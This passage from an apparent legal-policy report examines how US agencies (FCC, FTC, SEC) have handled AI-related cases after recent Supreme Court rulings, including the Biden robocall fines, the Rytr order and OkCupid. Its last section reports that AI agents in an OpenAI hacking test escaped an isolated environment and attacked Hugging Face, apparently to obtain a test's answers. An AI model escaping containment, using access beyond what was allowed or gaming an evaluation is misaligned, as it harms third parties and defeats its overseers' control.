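Fear of losing in court may have contributed, but *Loper Bright* was not the main legal threat. The SEC relied partly on a 2010 provision that lets it restrict conflicts of interest that it "deems" contrary to the public interest, and *Loper Bright* requires judges to respect that kind of explicit grant of discretion. The bigger obstacle was a Fifth Circuit decision three weeks earlier, which held that the provision protects only retail customers and struck down SEC rules for advisers to private funds. The SEC's settlements don't fit the argument either. In March 2024, while the proposal was still pending and *Chevron* was still law, it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Penalties for lying to customers could not have replaced a rule on software that steers them.

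Research on a wider range of cases also gives little support to the idea that challengers now win far more often. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, which examined the first 14 months of decisions, describes an emerging consensus that the effect on outcomes has been "more muted than anticipated". The center, which favors stronger regulation, nonetheless argued in *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* (October 2026) that the ruling had moved a great deal of power from the elected branches to judges. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (2026) replied that the center's data hardly suggested a massive shift. The two groups disagree about whether *Loper Bright* was a good decision, but neither has shown that agencies have lost a large number of rules in court.

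However, court decisions don't show which rules agencies never proposed because they expected to lose. This deterrent effect would be greatest where an agency had to stretch an old statute to cover something new. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A rule governing these models would have been a natural candidate for deference under *Chevron*.

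Settlements mostly avoid judges, but they did so before 2024 too. No company contested the deletion orders that the FTC obtained before *Loper Bright*, and the agency kept making rules afterward. In August 2024, six weeks after the decision, it finalized a ban on fake reviews, including those written by AI, and the ban took effect that October.

After losing the cancellation rule, the FTC got the result it wanted from one company through a settlement. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds over claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC had filed that case in 2023 under the subscription law ROSCA, before it finished the rule. Amazon settled a few days into the trial, after the judge had ruled that it broke the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. The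 FTC got a better settlement because the judge had agreed with its reading of the law.

### The FTC had little deference to lose

The FTC depended on *Chevron* less than the FCC did. In 1994 Congress wrote the three-part unfairness test into the FTC Act, so the agency does not have to persuade a judge to accept its own definition. The FTC set out the deception test itself in a 1983 policy statement, but courts have applied it for decades, and *Loper Bright* left earlier holdings in place even where they relied on *Chevron*.

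The FTC also brings many cases directly in federal court, where it argues like any other plaintiff. In 2015, when the hotel company Wyndham disputed the FTC's power to sue over poor data security, the Third Circuit ruled for the agency without deferring to it, treating the dispute as an ordinary question about what the statute meant. In administrative cases, the Supreme Court had allowed the FTC "some deference" on whether a practice was unfair but left legal questions to the courts. The FTC keeps a more useful advantage in administrative cases, because the FTC Act makes its factual findings conclusive if evidence supports them.

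The FTC has more at stake when it writes rules, but the statute helps there too. Congress told it to "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive, and under *Loper Bright* an instruction to define a term is a grant of discretion. A judge would still decide whether a rule on AI stayed within the limits of unfairness and deception. The FTC's rulemaking is slow because Congress gave it a much longer process than most agencies follow. In August 2022 the agency began considering rules on commercial surveillance, including the use of algorithms, and it had not proposed any when its leadership changed in January 2025.

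The loss of deference would therefore make little difference in a typical AI case. Suppose a company quietly changes its privacy policy and trains a model on customers' old messages, and the FTC sues in federal court over the practice as unfair. The judge would have to decide whether losing control of private messages is a "substantial injury" when nobody lost money. The FTC could point to its earlier orders, but most of those were settlements. It would have faced the same difficulty before *Loper Bright*, and its best response would be evidence that customers were harmed.

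## The New Hampshire robocall: fines after the jury-trial rulings

The FCC fined the man behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million under an older law against faking caller ID, and did not need its ruling on "artificial" voices for this. In late 2025 he was still refusing to pay. *Jarkesy*, the ruling against the SEC's in-house fraud fines, had also cast doubt on the FCC's fines. That doubt lasted until *FCC v. AT&T* in June 2026.

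### The calls and the fine

The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) describes how Kramer, a political consultant, planned the calls. He wrote a script in which President Biden told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", then paid a street magician $150 to turn it into a recording imitating Biden's voice with Eleven Labs software. On January 21, 2024, two days before the state's primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. On Kramer's instructions, the company made the calls appear to come from a former state party chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. The former chair spent that evening and the next day correcting the message.

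The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 prohibits false caller ID when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC could have fined Kramer up to $14,067 per call. It started at $1,000 per call, doubled that because he acted deliberately and caused serious harm, and multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost him about $19.2 million. The cloned voice helped prove his intent and justify the higher rate, but a human impressionist using the same false number could have broken the same law. The order did not cover Eleven Labs.

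Kramer never contested the fine. The commissioners proposed it in May 2024 and made it final in September. Nathan Simington dissented. Earlier that month, he had said he would oppose every FCC fine until the agency worked out what *Jarkesy* allowed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024).

In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. In November the federal judge in the League of Women Voters' lawsuit ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from making similar calls anywhere in the country. Kramer had not appeared in court to defend himself. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court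 Order* (2025) reported that he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC.

The FCC cannot collect the $6 million itself. The Justice Department would have to sue Kramer by the end of September 2029, and it does not appear to have done so yet. The federal government therefore apparently has no enforceable judgment for its fine, while the three voters have one for $22,500.

### The carrier that settled

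The FCC had more success with Lingo Telecom, a phone company that put 3,978 of the calls onto the network. Carriers rate each call to tell other carriers how far they can trust its caller ID. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating because its customer, a calling company it had served for 16 years, had certified that its clients were entitled to the numbers they used. Lingo did not check further. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine for breaking the rating rules, and in August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million.

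The FCC's settlement, *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), gave Lingo a year to pay in four installments. For three years, Lingo may give the top rating only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself assigned. It must also check business customers' identities against official records, and it may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash for carrying calls.

Lingo agreed that the penalty was a debt to the government, that late payments would accrue interest, and that it would give up any right to a new trial if the government sued to enforce the settlement. Kramer agreed to no terms, so the FCC can collect Lingo's smaller, negotiated penalty much more easily than the fine it imposed on Kramer.

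### *Jarkesy* and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" involving more than twenty dollars. Historically, courts of law used juries, while courts of equity decided cases without them and usually issued orders such as injunctions. To decide whether a modern case needs a jury, judges ask whether it more closely resembles a case heard at law or one heard in equity.

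In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed a fraud case that the SEC had decided in-house, imposing a $300,000 penalty on the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm. The Congressional Research Service explains that the remedy mattered most to the Court. A civil penalty is a punishment, which makes it the kind of remedy that courts of law impose. The charge also closely resembled the fraud claims that juries had long heard. The Court recognizes an exception for "public rights", which lets agencies decide matters such as immigration and patents without a jury, but it refused to extend the exception to a claim so similar to ordinary fraud.

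On this reasoning, Kramer's fine looked even more vulnerable than a typical FCC fine. It was meant to punish him, and the FCC had justified it partly by going through the elements of common-law fraud. The agency found all of them except reliance on the lie, which the caller ID law does not require.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that *Jarkesy* could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties. The effect has been smaller so far. By November 2025, federal courts had rejected 34 of 38 challenges based on the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Agencies Avoid Disaster After High Court's In-House Judge Ruling* (2025). Some agencies did change course, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which ended its pending in-house cases in September 2024, according to Arnold & Porter (2025).

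The SEC had less to change after *Jarkesy*. It had filed virtually all its contested cases in federal court since 2018, according to Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Decision in SEC v. Jarkesy Limits the SEC's Ability*. That year the Supreme Court ruled in *Lucia* that the agency had appointed its in-house judges improperly. The main effect of *Jarkesy* was to rule out a return to bringing those cases in-house.

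The SEC can still ban people from the industry without a jury. In a case involving two advisers who had already settled a fraud suit, a federal judge in Washington held that *Jarkesy* covers penalties but not suspensions and bans, according to DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026). If other courts agree, the SEC could ban an adviser who lies about using AI in an in-house proceeding, but it would need a jury to fine him even $1,000 unless he settled.

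### Fines that companies agree to

People who settle waive their right to a jury. The SEC often files settled fraud cases in-house, as The Texas Lawbook notes, even though it takes contested ones to court. It has settled such cases in-house with companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice often called "AI washing".

The first two were the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, in March 2024. Delphia had claimed that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, and the SEC found that it did not. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

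Both settled three months before *Jarkesy*, so only later cases can show how the SEC reacted to it. In October 2024 the SEC announced an in-house settlement with the investment firm Rimar Capital and two of its leaders, who agreed to penalties totaling $310,000 over claims about AI trading. In January 2025 it settled in-house with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders, and imposed no fine. The SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, in federal court, accusing him of passing off the work of human contractors as AI.

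The SEC therefore went on collecting agreed fines for AI washing after it lost the power to impose them in-house. For penalties of a few hundred thousand dollars, a jury trial would probably cost a company more than it could save. These settlements are also evidence against the substitution claim. The SEC had lost an ordinary remedy, at least on paper, but its orders in these cases still used familiar remedies such as fines and commitments to stop the conduct, and did not require the companies to delete their software.

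### How an FCC fine works

An FCC fine, which the law calls a forfeiture, goes through several stages:

1. The FCC investigates and sends a notice that sets out the charges and usually proposes an amount.
2. The accused person or company can respond in writing. Kramer acknowledged by email that he had received his notice but offered no defense.
3. The FCC issues a forfeiture order if it still believes that a violation occurred.
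4. The recipient can pay and ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The court decides legal questions for itself, but it largely defers to the FCC on the facts, and there is no jury.
5. The recipient can instead refuse to pay. The FCC then refers the matter to the Justice Department, which has five years from the date of the order to sue. In that trial the government has to prove the violation from scratch, and the defendant can insist on a jury.

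Kramer's refusal put him at the last stage. The companies that took the question to the Supreme Court had chosen to pay and appeal.

### *FCC v. AT&T*

In 2024 the FCC fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint a total of roughly $196 million for failing to protect customers' location data, which the carriers had given to middlemen who sold it to other businesses. All four carriers paid and appealed, relying on *Jarkesy*. The Fifth Circuit cancelled AT&T's $57 million fine, reasoning that a trial came too late once the FCC had already found the company guilty and set its punishment. Appeals courts in New York and Washington upheld the other fines because the carriers could have refused to pay and waited for a jury trial.

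The Supreme Court sided with the FCC on June 4, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Seventh Amendment does not require a jury at any particular stage, as long as a defendant can have one before his rights are conclusively settled. Unlike the SEC, the FCC cannot seize anything from the people it fines, and it cannot charge interest on an unpaid fine or hold the fine against a company in other proceedings. Roberts concluded that the FCC order's "only legal effect" is to let the Justice Department sue. Patel, Neal and Aqua (2026) report that he compared the order to the letter a worker must get from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before filing a discrimination suit.

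The carriers objected that if they paid, they lost the chance of a jury, and if they refused, they faced a public accusation from their main regulator while they waited for a trial that might never happen. Roberts replied that if the Justice Department never sues, "the carriers' jury right does not attach in the first place", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). He added that criminal defendants face choices at least as hard when they decide whether to plead guilty.

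The Court also let defendants in collection suits dispute both the facts and the FCC's reading of the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) explains. Some lower courts, including courts in the Fifth Circuit, where Kramer lives, had let them dispute only the facts. Defendants can now use *AT&T* together with *Loper Bright*. A company fined for using accent-changing software on live calls, for example, could refuse to pay and ask the judge to decide afresh whether the voice was "artificial".

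### Justice Thomas's dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment but would have refunded the carriers' payments and let them respond to the orders again with a correct understanding of the law. They had paid because they believed in good faith that they had to, and the FCC had encouraged that belief by maintaining that it could enforce its fines before any jury trial. The majority took no position on whether the wording of the orders had misled the carriers.

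Kramer's order shows why someone might be misled. The FCC wrote that it "imposed" a penalty and that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, and Jessica Rosenworcel, then the agency's chair, warned robocallers that "you will pay". The order mentions that the FCC may refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, but it does not explain that Kramer would owe nothing unless the government sued and won. Now that the Court has ruled, a large carrier's lawyers can explain this, but a small company without lawyers might still pay a fine that it could have contested before a jury.

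The carriers got much of what they wanted for future cases. At the hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the majority, told their lawyer that they seemed to have "won on the law going forward", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Fine Powers*.

### What a fine is worth before it binds

A commentator in the National Law Review argued that the Court upheld the FCC's power because "it isn't really much of a power at all". That fairly describes the power's effect on Kramer, who holds no FCC license and does not seem to mind the publicity, but it is less true of a phone company. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers point out that the FCC can still put a company through a long investigation, publish detailed findings against it and leave it waiting years for a trial. Many companies would rather settle than go through that.

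The FCC also has faster tools. On February 6, 2024, about two weeks after the New Hampshire calls, it told all American phone companies that they could refuse Lingo's calls if Lingo did not deal with the illegal ones within 48 hours. This threat put Lingo's whole business at risk, and the FCC could make it without a jury or the Justice Department. The substitution claim cannot explain the threat, because the FCC made it more than four months before *Jarkesy*. Patel and colleagues caution that *AT&T* does not settle how courts would treat other FCC powers, such as revoking licenses or ordering a company to change its conduct.

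The table compares the kinds of fine by when the recipient has to pay.

| Fine | Does the recipient have to pay? | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| SEC fraud penalty imposed in-house, before *Jarkesy* | Yes, and the government could take it from wages or tax refunds | None |
| SEC penalty in a settlement, such as Delphia's | Yes, by agreement | Waived |
| FCC forfeiture order, such as Kramer's | Only if the Justice Department sues and wins | Available in that suit |
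| FCC settlement, such as Lingo's | Yes, by agreement, with interest if late | Waived |

Federal agencies normally refer overdue debts to the Treasury, which can deduct them from tax refunds. Patel and colleagues think an unpaid FCC fine is probably not a debt until a court orders payment, so Kramer could resist a deduction. Lingo signed away the right to make that argument.

The ruling also weakens the FCC's position when it negotiates. Suppose a company that makes AI sales calls faces a $2 million fine, and the FCC offers to settle for $1 million, as it did with Lingo. The company thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the Justice Department will sue and, if it does, a 75 percent chance that the government will win the full amount. It expects a trial to cost $800,000 in legal fees. Refusing to pay would then cost the company $575,000 on average, which is less than the settlement. Settling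 would cost less only if the chance of a suit were above about 43 percent. A company that fears for its reputation or needs the FCC's goodwill might settle anyway.

Robocallers have probably faced little risk of a suit. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2019 that the FCC had issued more than $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, according to TechYes (2019). These figures are old, and some of the cases may still have been pending. FBT Gibbons noted after *AT&T* that the Justice Department had not published a policy on which unpaid fines it would pursue.

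The department can win when it does sue. Scott Rhodes, a Montana man, made 4,959 robocalls with false caller ID, and the FCC fined him $9.9 million, or about $2,000 a call, the same rate it later applied to Kramer. The Justice Department sued to collect the fine (*Department of Justice Files Suit to Recover Forfeiture Penalty*), and a federal court ordered Rhodes to pay the full amount and issued an injunction against him. The department would also have strong evidence against Kramer, who told investigators that he deliberately chose the former party chair's number. His acquittal would not prevent a suit, because the criminal jury applied state election law and a higher standard of proof. He could still tell a new jury that he meant to warn people about AI, not to defraud them.

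The ruling matters beyond the FCC because at least eleven other federal statutes use a similar procedure, according to a brief that the Congressional Research Service cites. Congress could use the same procedure in a law on AI, letting a regulator investigate companies and propose fines without a jury trial first. The regulator would then depend on the Justice Department to sue companies that refuse to pay, and the department might have other priorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could avoid this by letting the agency file its own suits. The SEC already does so, which is why it could move its contested fraud cases to federal court years before *Jarkesy*. The FCC cannot sue on its own to collect a fine, even though it won at the Supreme Court and the SEC lost.

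## Rytr: a consent order made and withdrawn

A company has to pay an FCC fine only if it agrees to or loses a trial. Most of the FTC's orders against AI companies have also depended on the company's agreement. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled one of these orders, which the software company Rytr had accepted a year earlier and which banned it from selling review-writing tools. No court had ruled against the ban. The two commissioners who cancelled it had concluded that Rytr never broke the law, and one of them had originally opposed the case.

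### The review generator

Rytr sells software that drafts text for 43 purposes, such as emails, blog posts and song lyrics. In April 2021 it added a tool for drafting customer reviews. A subscriber entered some keywords or a product's name, chose a tone and language, and received up to three drafts. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited text of every kind, and nobody could subscribe to the review tool alone, as Ferguson (2024) pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

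The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details unrelated to anything the subscriber had typed, so they would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. In letters answering public comments, the FTC (2024) wrote that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and that one subscriber had generated reviews for garage door repair companies all over the country.

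The FTC charged Rytr with deception for giving subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers, a theory under which a company can be liable for supplying the tools for someone else's fraud. It also charged that the service was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use.

The order prohibited Rytr from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews. Rytr paid nothing and had already withdrawn the feature. It could still sell a general writing tool that would produce a review on request, as long as it did not market the tool for that purpose. Three consumer groups asked the FTC to make Rytr block requests clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk, but the agency left the order unchanged.

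Refunds would have been a poor remedy here even before *AMG*, because Rytr's subscribers got the software they paid for, and shoppers misled by a fake review had paid some other company. The ban therefore did not replace money that the FTC could once have won, and the case is weak evidence for the substitution claim.

### How the FTC makes a consent order

FTC staff investigate a company and draft a complaint. If the company wants to settle, its lawyers and the staff negotiate an agreement and a proposed order. As is usual in these agreements, Rytr did not admit liability and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. It also promised to obey the proposed order from the day it signed, before the order became final.

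The commissioners then vote, and need only "reason to believe" that the company broke the law and that a case would serve the public interest. On September 25, 2024, they accepted Rytr's agreement by three votes to two and opened it to public comment for 30 days. After that period, the commission can withdraw from the agreement or make the order final (Federal Register, 2024).

The commission replied to eight commenters. Four supported the case, including the groups that wanted a stricter order. The other four opposed it, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the technology trade group TechNet. On December 16 the commission approved the order unchanged by the same 3–2 vote.

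Rytr could have faced civil penalties for any breach after that date. Its duties to report and keep records resembled Everalbum's. If the government had sued Rytr for breaking the order, the order's 20-year term would have restarted from the date of the lawsuit, unless the suit failed.

### Why a company accepts terms it might defeat in court

A consent order can go further than a judge would because the company agrees to it. If Rytr had fought the case, the FTC would have had to prove a violation of Section 5 and show that the ban was reasonably related to it. Because Rytr settled, no judge considered either question.

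Fighting an FTC complaint is often not worth the cost, even for a company that expects to win. If a feature earns $200,000 a year and defending it would cost $2 million, the company would need ten years of revenue from the feature to recover its legal fees. Rytr had even less to gain, since it had already stopped offering the feature and the FTC was not asking for money.

One of the FTC's Republican commissioners made a similar complaint that autumn in a dissent in an oil merger case, also printed in the Federal Register. The commissioner argued that a settlement with an innocent company "reveals much about the Commission's power, but nothing about the law". The same is true of a settlement with a guilty company, which may sign because it expects to lose. Outsiders usually cannot tell which kind of company has signed.

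The FTC's standards may also slip when its lawyers do not expect a trial. Republican commissioner Melissa Holyoak raised this concern about Rytr, citing a former commissioner who had made the point in 2008. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she argued that the FTC should not use settlements to obtain orders that a court would be very unlikely to grant. Other companies watch these settlements and may change their products for fear of being next. The majority replied to critics that its case was narrow and did not mean that every review generator was illegal. But a company deciding whether to launch one would have had no court ruling on which generators were legal.

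### The dispute over Rytr's liability

Ferguson traced the FTC's deception theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing maker that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Court held the maker responsible. Courts later applied the theory to companies that supplied misleading marketing materials and to makers of game boards for illegal lotteries, which had no honest use.

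Rytr's tool could write honest reviews as well as false ones. Ferguson argued that the seller of such a product is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive people. Otherwise, he argued, the FTC could prosecute the makers of pencils and word processors. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court refused to treat selling the recorder as a violation of copyright law merely because some owners used it to copy television programs illegally.

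His best evidence was the FTC's own rulemaking. Earlier in 2024 the agency had considered a provision that would make companies liable for supplying the means to impersonate a business or government office. Commenters objected that it would punish suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing, so the FTC dropped the provision and proposed a new version that required knowledge. A few months later it charged Rytr without alleging that the company knew about any deception.

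Holyoak focused on the unfairness charge and doubted that the tool was likely to cause substantial injury. The FTC had not identified any review from Rytr that anyone had posted. She also thought the agency had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind the customer that her dog had begun to shed more. Even if Rytr had broken the law, Holyoak considered a complete ban too broad, since any harm came from misuse by some subscribers.

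The dissenters had more difficulty explaining the heaviest users. The review tool had existed for about 1,250 days when the FTC announced its case, so someone who generated 10,000 reviews over that period would have averaged about eight a day. Holyoak objected that the complaint did not address exactly how much time had passed. But according to Hogan Lovells, the FTC said some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, including in a single month, which is more than anyone could honestly write about products they had bought.

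Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the case if the tool had no legitimate use. So the disagreement was partly about how people used the tool, which a trial could have settled. The usage figures might also have helped the FTC argue that Rytr had reason to know what its heaviest users were doing. The agency never made that argument, and the settlement ruled out a trial.

### Setting the order aside

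President Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chair in January 2025. In July the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy, the FTC's cancellation of the Rytr order on December 22 was its first action under the plan.

The FTC Act lets the agency reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relied on the public interest and did not need a judge's approval. The agency would ordinarily have notified Rytr of its plan and given the company 30 days to answer, but Rytr consented and waived that step.

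Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners left, found that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5, for much the same reasons as the 2024 dissents. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing material or knew of any fraud, and it acknowledged that the tool had honest uses. They also found that the order burdened a young industry. This policy reason depended on the legal one, because they reasoned that an order could not protect anyone if it corrected no violation.

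Courts had scrutinized that legal conclusion no more than the one it replaced. Rytr was glad to be rid of the order, and the consumer groups that had supported the order were not parties to the case. A later commission could not simply restore the ban, but it could use the same theory against another company. A judge would then have to decide whether the theory was right, without deferring to either commission's legal view.

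The FTC still prosecutes fake reviews. Fox Rothschild (2026) notes that the agency sent companies a letter stressing its 2024 rule against them, and describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to the people who misuse it. A business that posts 10,000 invented reviews can still face penalties under the rule, whichever software it used. But the FTC has to find each such business, whereas the Rytr order stopped one supplier from serving any of them.

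### OkCupid and Cox Media Group

The next test of the FTC's approach, like Everalbum's case, involved photos and face recognition. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Reuters' *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai's founder had asked for the data after realizing that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount" of it. Clarifai trained face recognition models on the photos. The FTC alleged that sharing the photos broke OkCupid's privacy policy, and that OkCupid and its affiliate Match had hidden the transfer and tried to obstruct the investigation.

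The companies settled on March 30, 2026. They agreed not to misrepresent how they handle personal data, but did not have to pay anything or arrange for any data or models to be deleted. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that, unlike many earlier FTC privacy orders, the proposed order did not require an ongoing compliance program or notice to users.

On the same day, Meador told a privacy conference that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures". But *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all options were "on the table" and that a remedy had to solve the problem.

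Under the substitution claim, we would expect a deletion order in the OkCupid case. The FTC could not seek penalties for the violations it alleged, and Section 13(b) no longer allowed refunds. Section 19 offered little help because its three-year limit had expired before a newspaper revealed the 2014 transfer in 2019. In 2024 and early 2025 the FTC had required location-data companies to delete products without making them pay, but it did not require deletion here. Its legal powers were essentially the same in both periods, while its leadership had changed.

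The comparison is imperfect because OkCupid did not own the models and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. An order could still have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete the models, as Rite Aid had to ask the third parties that received its images.

Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data anyway, and later told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had criticized the settlement, that it had also deleted the models. Clarifai is under no FTC order, so the agency could not fine it for violating one if a copy remained. The company did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

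The FTC has been tougher when companies lie about what their AI can do. Cox Media Group, a broadcaster and marketing company, sold local businesses an advertising service called "Active Listening". According to the FTC, Cox and two smaller firms falsely claimed that an AI-powered service could pick up conversations through people's phones and other devices and use them to target ads, and that those people had agreed.

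In August 2026 the FTC finalized its orders against the three companies. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the $930,000 will help Cox's customers recover some of what they spent. Because the companies agreed to pay, the FTC did not have to use the slow Section 19 process.

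| | Rytr | OkCupid and Match | Cox Media Group and two partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Final December 2024 | Proposed March 2026 | Final August 2026 |
| Allegation | Supplying a tool for fake reviews | Breaking a privacy promise | False claims about an AI product |
| Payment | None | None | $930,000 |
| Source of the order | The FTC | A federal court, under Section 13(b) | The FTC |
| Intended length | 20 years | No end date | 20 years |
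| Who can cancel it | The FTC | A judge | The FTC |

The last row matters if a later commission wants to withdraw these orders. The OkCupid settlement is the mildest of the three but may be the hardest to undo, because once a judge signs the order, the FTC cannot cancel it without going back to court. The FTC can reopen the Cox orders by itself, as it did with Rytr's.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The order against Cox runs until 2046, and five presidential elections will take place before then. The winner of each will be able to replace every FTC commissioner immediately, a power presidents have had since June 29, 2026.

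Congress had tried to prevent this by giving the five commissioners seven-year terms and letting the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these, telling them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. As Mayer Brown (2026) recounts, Bedoya later resigned, so his legal claims lapsed, and a federal judge ruled that Slaughter could return to work. The Supreme Court put that ruling on hold in September 2025 and agreed to hear the case.

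In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned for the U.S. Supreme Court's 6–3 majority that officials who enforce the law act as the president's assistants, so he must be able to dismiss them. Roberts relied on decisions by the first Congress in 1789 and on a 1926 ruling about a postmaster whom President Wilson had fired. The Court had assumed in *Humphrey's Executor* that the FTC did not exercise executive power, and Roberts noted that Slaughter herself did not defend that assumption.

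Slaughter argued that courts should let Congress protect certain officials when it has good reason. Roberts answered that this would put no real limit on Congress, which could take most of the Justice Department out of the president's control. The ruling could also affect ordinary federal workers. Law scholar Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Court had made no exception for their civil service protections, although other precedents protect them. FTC staff who check whether companies obey the agency's orders depend on those protections.

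The ruling did not cancel any FTC order, and the Rytr decision came six months before it. But the dismissals may have made that decision possible. Holyoak had left the commission by December 2025. If Slaughter and Bedoya had still been there and had opposed the cancellation, the vote would have been two to two, and the order would have stayed in force until Trump filled a vacant seat. Even under the old law, he could have expected a Republican majority eventually, but removal at will lets a new president reverse the agency's policy without waiting for vacancies or confirmations.

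A president who dislikes an order can leave it unenforced without the FTC cancelling it. Commissioners whom he can fire at will can stop investigating breaches, and the Justice Department can decline to sue for penalties. A later president, however, could appoint commissioners who strictly enforce the orders against Cox and revive the theory the FTC used against Rytr. Companies therefore have less reason to treat either a strict order or a lenient policy as permanent.

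### The argument for letting a new commission undo old orders

Withdrawing an order can be a lawful correction. If Rytr did not violate Section 5, the FTC had no authority to restrict its business for 20 years, and Rytr's consent did not make the accusation true. Congress gave the agency the power to reopen orders to let it fix mistakes without a lawsuit. Rytr would have had difficulty correcting this order itself because it had waived its right to go to court.

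The original order could also be criticized as political. The majority made it final five weeks before Trump's inauguration, over the objections of the two commissioners who would remain. Commissioners who use a disputed theory in a settlement, knowing that no court will review it, have little ground to complain when their successors abandon the theory, also without court review.

The Court's argument about accountability also has merit. Under the old system, voters who disliked the FTC's treatment of AI companies could not be sure whom to blame, since the president could not fire the commissioners responsible. Roberts added that officials outside the president's control often answer to members of Congress instead. Now the president is clearly responsible for the agency's decisions.

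Voters choose a president for many reasons, and few will have an opinion about Rytr. Commissioners from the other party used to provide a more specific check because they saw the evidence and published their objections. Ferguson and Holyoak did this in 2024, and the FTC later adopted much of their reasoning. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's warning in September 2025 that letting the president fire commissioners could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence".

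The two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, approved the OkCupid and Cox settlements 2–0. PPC Land (2026) reports that the other three seats were vacant when the Cox orders became final. No commissioner published a dissent asking why OkCupid did not have to seek deletion of the models, so that question was left to members of Congress who had not seen the investigation.

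## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: consumer law applied to AI agents

Nine months after it cancelled the Rytr order, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. Congress has passed no law on how companies must control agents, so the FTC is relying on Section 5's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under state laws that are just as general but let the state ask for fines immediately.

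### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents using those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which draws on the state's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded they were probably trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found they had reached five customer datasets, while OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or the availability of its services.

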